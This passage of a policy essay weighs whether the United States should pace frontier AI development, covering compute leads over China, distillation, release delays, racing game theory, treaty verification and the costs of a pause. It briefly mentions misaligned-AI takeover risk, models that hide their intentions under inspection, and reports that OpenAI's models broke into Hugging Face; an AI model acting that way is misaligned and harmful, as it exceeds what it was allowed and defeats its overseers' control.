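The effect also depends on how long the limit lasts. A one-time cut in compute sets American developers back by a fixed number of months, but a freeze reduces their lead further each time China adds chips. If Chinese compute doubled every year during a freeze, a hypothetical rate, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of its compute lead each year.

Selling American chips to China could reduce the American lead more than many proposals for pacing would. Alexander, again using figures from the Institute for Progress, wrote that allowing the direct chip sales under discussion in 2025 would shrink the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would shorten the American lead by about seven and a half months, more than twice the effect of halving American compute. He complained that many people who oppose safety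 rules because of China support these sales. His complaint shows that those people are inconsistent, but it doesn't answer someone who opposes both the rules and the sales.

### Waiting longer before release

A government could instead let companies develop models at full speed but make them test each one for longer before release. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. It expects such a delay to preserve the true American lead and perhaps increase it.

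Suppose an American company would normally release a model in March, and Chinese companies would then start training their own models on its answers. If the law delays the release until September, the Chinese companies have to wait too. Meanwhile, the American company can use the model internally and build the next one. If copying saves Chinese companies about six months, a six-month delay could set them back roughly as much as it sets back the American models on sale. The gap between the two countries' public models would then stay about the same, while the gap between China's models and the best unreleased American ones would grow.

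If copying American models saved Chinese developers only three months, a six-month delay in releasing those models could set the developers back by at most three months, so the gap between public models would shrink by about three months. The United States would still have the better models, but its businesses and armed forces could not use them yet. American AI companies would also lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese competitors.

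The argument therefore depends on how much China copies, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never passes it. It cites a report in which Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. Training one model on another's output does work. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its most powerful model to train a small one, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But DeepSeek was copying its own model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from American ones.

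Several observers think distillation gets too much credit for China's progress. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that it improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain that progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined an earlier set of accusations by Anthropic and found the likely benefit to the Chinese companies very mixed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) says companies use copied answers mainly to get a model started, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training rewards its successes. Beren adds that Chinese companies could instead pay experts at home to write training data, and that they copy mostly because it is cheaper.

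A follower can learn in other ways too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers who gossip, change employers or reconstruct a breakthrough from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Sometimes competitors may only need to know that something can be done. A slower frontier would give Chinese companies fewer discoveries to follow, so the water-skier comparison could be right even if distillation matters less than the institute estimates.

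In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff not to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites Chinese press reports that he thought copying could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the decision, which suggests that copying helps. If more Chinese companies make the same choice, they will depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown will slow them less.

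American efforts to stop distillation could have a similar effect. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If this continues, the United States would have a longer lead to use for safety. But China would then depend more on its own work and slow down less when the United States did, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

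The defences may fail, and then the longer lead would not last. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign addresses and sometimes sell their customers' conversations as training data. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but programmers who use the model must still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese companies can run the copied code and train on what works.

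### What could make a slowdown cost more?

All of these estimates assume that a month of lead will matter about as much in the future as it has in the past. That would no longer be true if AI did most of the work of improving AI, because the leader's models would help build their successors and a few months' lead could become an enormous advantage. A limit on using AI for AI research, one of the restrictions ChinaTalk considers, would give up this advantage. Chinese researchers suggest that self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have. If they are right, the United States could wait longer to use the technique without losing its lead, though nobody knows how much longer.

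Theft would undermine the case for delaying releases. Outsiders cannot distil an unreleased model, but a spy or hacker could still steal it by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a longer delay gives them more time to do so. Alexander sees this as a point in favour of safety laws, because SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights. Krishnan replied that companies already guard something worth billions of dollars, and that theft did not seem to be driving Chinese progress.

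Chinese chip production is a slower threat to the American lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and it cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 per cent of the AI chips that Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also finds serious bottlenecks but notes that Chinese hardware is catching up. Alexander wrote that China expects to need about ten years to match American chip production. New factories are unlikely to close the gap during a six-month delay, but the decade-long halt that some academics have proposed would give China enough time to do so if it did not take part.

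### Would companies move abroad?

Belrose expected a national pause to push AI work abroad, and Chinese companies have already shown that they can easily move such work across borders to avoid a rule. American export controls stop Nvidia from selling them its best chips, but Nvidia can still sell those chips to data centres outside China that rent them to Chinese companies. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and much of the other rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

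American companies could do the same if a US law restricted only data centres in the United States. They could build new centres in another country, or rent some of the capacity that Chinese customers have recently had to give up. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that tighter American rules on chip rental had left Asian data centres with more computing power than they could rent out.

A rule would be much harder to escape if it applied to a company wherever it trains its models, or to every model sold in the United States. The government can also put pressure on the places where developers might go. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The new rental rules have reportedly led one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, to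 postpone its releases. These cases show that a country that controls the supply of chips can restrict work that moves abroad, although the United States took years to close the loophole.

Researchers could leave more easily than data centres, but so far few have reason to choose China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese AI companies pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. A modest slowdown would leave most of these American advantages in place. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would still have about eight times as much as Chinese companies. A long halt might drive away people who want to work on the most advanced models, but we can't estimate how many would leave from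 retention figures for a period of rapid American growth.

### How long a lead is enough?

Some people think any loss of lead is dangerous, even if the United States stays ahead. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the country was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts." An article in War on the Rocks argues that the US military relies on the country's advantage in frontier models, so a smaller advantage weakens its defences. Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028 and warns that a neck-and-neck race would be destabilising. This worry is also about safety, since a developer with a rival close behind has less time to fix a dangerous model. Amodei has said that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

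These arguments justify keeping a lead, but they don't establish how large the lead needs to be. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Many told her that America would feel more comfortable about pacing itself once it was further ahead. She expects that moment will never come, because people judge the race by much more than model quality.

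Electricity is one of her examples. Many people conclude that China will win in AI because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and more power cannot make up for China's lack of advanced chips. People make similar claims about China's data, talent and skill at putting AI to use. Slowing down in the United States would change few of these things, yet each provides another reason to postpone a slowdown. Even if benchmarks show China well behind, people can still worry that it has some advantage the benchmarks miss.

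Qian explains why "get ahead first" can become a permanent excuse, but this doesn't prove that the fear of falling behind is always wrong. China may be strong in applications, and Alexander, who supports safety rules, also sees them as China's best chance of winning. A government could answer Qian's objection by deciding in advance how much of its lead it would give up, and for what. A three-month delay for safety tests would be easier to defend if officials had already named the smallest lead they would accept and the actual lead still exceeded it when the delay began.

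In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to gain a lasting lead by dropping its safeguards. He also disputes that deregulation reliably speeds up innovation, since clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He warns that weaker safeguards help hostile groups misuse AI and make companies more likely to release systems nobody can control.

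His first point is weaker against someone who believes that a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI starts to improve itself, because that person does not need the lead to last. The warning about safeguards is harder to answer, because being ahead of China does not protect the United States from its own models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a longer lead over China would not have stopped them.

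## When can rivals agree to hold back, and what would an agreement cost to run?

The United States could slow down without losing its lead if China slowed down as much. But each government would have to trust the other or find a way to check on it. How much checking they need depends partly on what each thinks it could gain by racing while the other holds back.

### Two versions of the race

Game theorists set out such choices in a table of payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the numbers below to describe a view they reject, that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. They don't name the two players, but the usual candidates are the United States and China. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

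| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

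Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think two of these payoffs are too high. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a hurried race makes catastrophes more likely, such as a takeover by misaligned AI or a war that one side starts to stop the other from winning. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The prize in the original table is enough power to dominate everyone else, but they doubt that a country only slightly ahead would have it. Its rivals could steal its model, or sabotage its data centres once they saw they were losing.

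They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but it still has an edge. At 3, racing against a restrained rival is exactly as good as holding back, and it is still better if the rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. That changes only if racing alone is worth less than 3. Suppose it is worth 2:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
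| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. With these numbers, the United States can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

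A government is in a stag hunt if it believes that racing alone would put it in enough danger. Suppose it gets 3 if both sides hold back. If it races alone, it gets 4 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. When its rival holds back, it then does better by holding back too only if the chance of losing control is above 25 per cent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If the chance of losing control were also 10 per cent, racing alone would be worth 3.6, more than holding back. But that treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If the government counts extinction as −10, racing alone is worth only 2.6, and it prefers restraint as long as its rival does too.

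Even a huge danger may not stop the race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race and deploy early however large the catastrophe could be, because they fear coming second. If China will race anyway, and a disaster would be equally likely and equally bad for the United States whether or not it joined in, the risk of disaster gives the United States no reason to stay out. This argument is weaker if a second racer makes both sides hurry and so adds to the danger.

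Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country can be certain its rival will race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain. In mid-2025 they thought an AGI race had not yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open to all. But they also cite the US government's AI Action Plan from that July, whose title includes "Winning the Race".

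### How much safety would racers give up?

Developers can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

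A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Less enmity or a higher µ always makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous.

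The surprising result is about information. The table applies their formulas to a µ of 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to give itself a chance. When everyone knows the ranking, a leader with a rival close behind must cut its own safety until the rival no longer gains by cutting further. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 would choose a safety level of only 0.2. But if enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

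In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team chooses its own safety level, and there is no agreement for inspectors to enforce. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to inspections, even though inspectors would find out how far each side had got. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave a dangerous equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach. Their result gives more reason to worry about published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, because each side can learn from them how close its rival is while neither is limited. It also suggests that inspectors should report whether a country has kept to a limit and say as little as possible about how good its models are.

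### When does cheating pay?

A self-interested country will keep an agreement if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that races in secret while its rival holds back gains 1, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If its rival has a 0.25 chance of catching it, the penalty must be above 4, which is more than the whole agreement is worth to the cheating country. If the chance is 0.1, the penalty must be above 10.

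Nobody could easily impose such a penalty on the United States or China. The most believable punishment is for the other side to start racing again, which would reduce the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2. That penalty of 2 deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above one half. An agreement between great powers therefore has to rely on good verification rather than harsh penalties.

Detection also has to come early. If a secret project produced AI powerful enough to dominate other countries, those countries might no longer be able to punish the violator.

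In a stag hunt, by contrast, a country gains nothing by cheating on a rival that keeps its word. Inspectors are still useful, but mainly to reassure each side that the other is holding back. So if advocates convinced both governments that racing is dangerous even when the other side holds back, they would make coordination easier, because an agreement would need less policing.

### What inspectors could check

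Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They wrote a complete draft treaty with a commentary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft for a worldwide moratorium, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

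Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would stop developers from greatly improving their existing models.

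Governments would have to find the chips to enforce these limits. The draft requires that every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned level of training.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 use seven megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and only two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, although the treaty text gives governments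 only 120 days to find and consolidate everything.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Ideally the chips would report this themselves, in a way that even a government could not falsify. Scher and colleagues expect that this mechanism would take two to five years to develop and another one or two to fit to existing chips. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Until the secure version was ready, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

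*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a reliable record of their own work. | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips. |
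| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware. |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work. | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems. |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations. | A government may choose a few loyal people for a secret project. |
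| Interviews | Inspectors question staff. | Some people lie well. |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies look for undeclared work. | Other countries may find the evidence hard to confirm. |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer had a 25 per cent chance of catching a cheat and that the layers were fully independent. Together they would catch a cheat 82 per cent of the time, so a penalty of just over 1.2 would outweigh a gain of 1. Only the last three layers, which depend on people, could be ready with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The last three alone would catch 58 per cent of cheats, and the threat of a renewed race would still be enough to deter cheating. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government that picks loyal staff for a secret military site weakens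 both whistleblowing and interviews.

The MIRI limit would also be much harder to verify than the rules Baker and colleagues had in mind. They considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months, such as training a frontier model that must pass safety tests before wide release. An agreement to test the biggest models would not cover smaller clusters, while the MIRI draft requires governments to find groups of 17 chips.

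### What inspectors would miss

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4×10²³ in five years, well below the threshold for their ban. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

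For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Such research is far harder to police than data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. But a few people with ordinary computers could still work on a new approach without attracting attention.

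Small clusters would also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and could exceed the treaty's training limit in 12 days. This may not be very dangerous, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips more than three years, so inspectors would have plenty of time to find them. But a hidden cluster would become much more dangerous if the research ban failed, because after five more years of progress in training methods, it could train a model as capable as that run would produce in about five days.

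Smuggling makes both problems worse. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to a million H100s have probably entered China illegally. Even if both governments declared all their chips, each would suspect the other of hiding some.

Inspectors could detect the training of a new model more easily than they could prove that an existing one was doing nothing dangerous. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, which kept the problem manageable. Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor, which suggests that people in the industry now expect models to help with that work. The longer governments delay an agreement, the more of this activity inspectors would have to monitor.

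### The price of running it

Negotiation could use up the time an agreement was meant to gain. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START I, a treaty that cut their nuclear arsenals, in 1991. It did not enter into force until 1994. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after nine years of talks developers would need almost 20,000 times less computing power for the same result, and any limit on computing power agreed at the start would be useless.

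The MIRI draft tries to deal with this by letting the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This makes the treaty easier to correct, but other members would have to accept new rules that only two governments had approved.

Nuclear inspections suggest how much staff and equipment an agreement would need. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. START I required hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The MIRI draft leaves the size of the budget to its Executive Council, whose members would pay. Inspectors would probably cost little next to the data centres they visited. The larger loss would be the useful work that chips could not do while switched off and the better models that nobody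 would be allowed to train. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead.

Inspections could also expose secrets. An American company would need approval from Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run, and the technical body would see all of the code and data. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and it allows less intrusive checks at military sites. But inspectors can remember what they have seen, and if the agreement collapsed, each side could use what it had learned about the other's methods in the race that followed. Baker and colleagues want machines to check models and code without showing them to the other side, but many of these tools do not exist yet.

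The agreement would also burden countries outside it. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and could add sanctions and visa bans. The draft allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in Iran, where the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked uranium centrifuges in 2010 and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that such deterrence could lead to wider military conflict. They also argue that it would slow AI progress but probably not stop it for good, because algorithms and chips would keep improving.

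These penalties would work best against weaker countries. Under the draft, every member of the Executive Council must approve a surprise inspection of a suspected site. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies, but this is a large gap in a treaty that depends mostly on those two governments.

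A country wanting to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters or make them unusable. A government leaving in order to race would have strong reason to refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### The case against AI safety treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (January 2025), the policy researchers McBride and Thierer argued that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They thought American leadership in AI was essential to national security, and that rivals would use any limit on American companies to catch up. They also doubted that AI would create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. This doubt matters to their conclusion because anyone who expects little danger has little reason to accept the burdens of a treaty.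 They were writing well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Some of their objections apply only to certain treaties. They point out that people disagree, even within one country, about what an "aligned" or "fair" model would be, so rival governments are unlikely to agree. This is a serious problem for a treaty about values, but it matters less for a limit on training runs, because governments can count chips and operations without sharing values.

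McBride and Thierer also argue that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need rare and expensive parts, while the cost of training a powerful model is falling. Inspectors would probably also need detailed access to models, data and code, which the two think companies and governments are highly unlikely to allow. MIRI's researchers agree that the cost of training is falling, which is why they want to ban some research. The objection about access is also strong for now, because the technology that could protect secrets during an inspection isn't ready.

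Their broadest claim is that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that AI safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations." The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a good test of this claim. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. For 13 years, each could inspect places where the other had made such missiles. At some factories, inspectors kept a permanent watch on the gates and could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them.

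So an illiberal rival did accept a binding limit on important weapons, along with foreign inspectors. But the United States withdrew in 2019, long after the inspections had ended, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty. McBride and Thierer are right to expect cheating eventually, but "never" is too strong. A similar delay of a few decades would give AI safety researchers a lot of time.

An AI treaty could tolerate less cheating than a missile treaty, however. A few illegal missiles would not have let either side dominate the other, but MIRI's researchers believe that a single superintelligence could destroy everyone. Their treaty would therefore have to prevent every serious violation.

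### Does it help that so few people have to agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks why people assume that coordination on AI is so difficult. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run companies that are building AI and say it poses a huge risk. She doubts that a mutual pause would fail if all four wanted one. They are rich, clever and powerful, and she thinks they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to check compliance. Those people include the leader of China, and Grace asks what would stop the four from persuading him, since he may respond to reasons and incentives like anyone else and the companies may have something he wants.

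An agreement is more likely to hold when there are fewer rivals. Suppose each rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, and that one defector ruins the agreement. A country with one rival can be 90 per cent confident that the agreement will hold, but a country with seven can be only 48 per cent confident, which is too low for restraint to be worthwhile in the stag hunt above. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that having fewer teams usually lowers the danger in its model.

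The company heads' calls for a slowdown in September 2026, five months after Grace's post, support her view that they could agree on the aim. But their proposals still depended on everyone slowing down together. Grace asks whether such people couldn't work out verification, but doesn't say how. Wealth and talent might speed up that work, but verification would still require both access to secret sites and chips that can report their own use.

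A handful of leaders could start a pause, but many more governments would have to join over time to keep it going. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, Scher and colleagues expect that the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a good test of Grace's argument, because a few leaders agreed to it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, although talks on a test ban had begun in the 1950s. Baker and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that a severe threat can push even rivals to cooperate relatively quickly. But the treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect, and the two superpowers did not agree to limit their size until 1974.

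A few leaders who were frightened enough might agree just as quickly to ban the largest training runs, which are the easiest for outsiders to detect. Such a ban would be much cheaper to run than MIRI's treaty, and it could slow frontier AI development for a while. But if it didn't also restrict research on algorithms, developers could keep making smaller runs more powerful, and the ban would lose much of its effect within a few years.

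## Could an international agreement that works do more harm than good?

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop developing more powerful AI, other governments join them, and nobody cheats. No country loses its lead, and less careful developers abroad don't take over the work. But the whole world has to wait for any benefits more powerful AI would have brought, and somebody has the power to prolong the wait.

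### Would the pause end?

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He thought a long pause would probably do harm, and that a short one might turn into a long one. He saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal limits with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He thought campaigners who asked for a pause in general terms would make a long delay more likely, even if they wanted a short one, because people who feared for their jobs or disliked change could take over the cause.

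A government could pass an indefinite ban openly, keep extending a temporary one, or write safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. Barnett compared the last of these to nuclear power in the United States, where companies may legally build new plants but total capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

He divided past moratoria into those that ended soon and those that became lasting bans. The first group included the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and the 2014 pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His examples of the second were the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and many countries' bans on cloning people and on editing genes that children would inherit.

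The DNA pause offers little reassurance that an AI pause could be lifted. It ended in 1975 because biologists agreed on how carefully a laboratory had to contain each kind of experiment. AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable standard. Many of them fear a model that hides its intentions even under close inspection, and Barnett doubted that companies could prove within decades that a model was not doing this. Each year of waiting would also add to the hardware overhang, which would make governments more nervous about restarting.

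But the lasting bans don't fit AI well either. Few people would gain much from human cloning, whereas many companies and governments would gain a great deal from stronger AI. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. The 1963 treaty lasted longer, but it let both countries keep testing underground. The nuclear precedent suggests instead that rivals abandon a pause when it stops something they badly want.

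Barnett's closest parallel is Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually closed every reactor. But the suspension was only part of the cause. In 2002, Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and its government had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident. Germans could also get electricity from other sources, whereas nobody could get stronger AI during a worldwide halt, so the pressure to end the halt would be greater.

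These cases make it believable that an AI pause would run years past its planned end, especially if governments had not agreed on the conditions for ending it. They give much less reason to expect a pause lasting generations, and Barnett himself did not find a permanent halt particularly plausible.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes another way a pause could drag on. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait. When the restart date comes, their successors may have the same reason to delay again. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about an international body with wide discretion over timing, which a successful agreement might create.

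### What does a year of delay cost?

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose someone cares only about people now alive and believes that advanced AI, if it went well, would prevent all of those deaths. For this person, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

That is the most demanding version of the test. The bar is lower if AI would do less good.

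| What successful AI would do | How much a one-year delay must cut the risk |
|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths | More than 0.75 percentage points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | More than 0.375 points |
| Prevent one death in ten | More than 0.075 points |
| Give everybody ten more years of life | More than 0.15 points |

The last row measures years of life lost instead of deaths. With a one-year delay, 60 million people would lose ten years each, or 600 million years in total. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and AI would give them ten more, then in an extinction 8 billion people would lose 50 years each, or 400 billion years in total. The delay therefore does as much harm as a 0.15 per cent chance of extinction.

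AI also can't save anyone if it kills everyone first, so a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers the bar in the top row from 0.75 to 0.6 points. But slow drug trials don't lower the bar much, because delaying the technology delays the trials too.

The agreement's scope also matters. During a pause on frontier models, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and governments could exempt specialised systems like AlphaFold 2. In that case, only the deaths that stronger general-purpose models would have prevented count against the pause.

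On the assumptions in the top row, the ten-year halt that some academics have proposed would have to cut the risk from AI by about 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts that risk at 5 per cent could not accept the halt on these terms, because it can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent could accept the halt if safety researchers used the time well. But governments don't have to commit to ten years at once. The early years of a pause may cut the risk far more than the later ones, so governments could decide each year whether another was worth it.

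### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance of catastrophe is x, building superintelligence gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

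These striking figures compare launching now with never launching, so they have little bearing on a temporary pause. Bostrom's next model does allow for waiting. Safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion every year, while people go on dying of other causes. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
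|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits in the table occur when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

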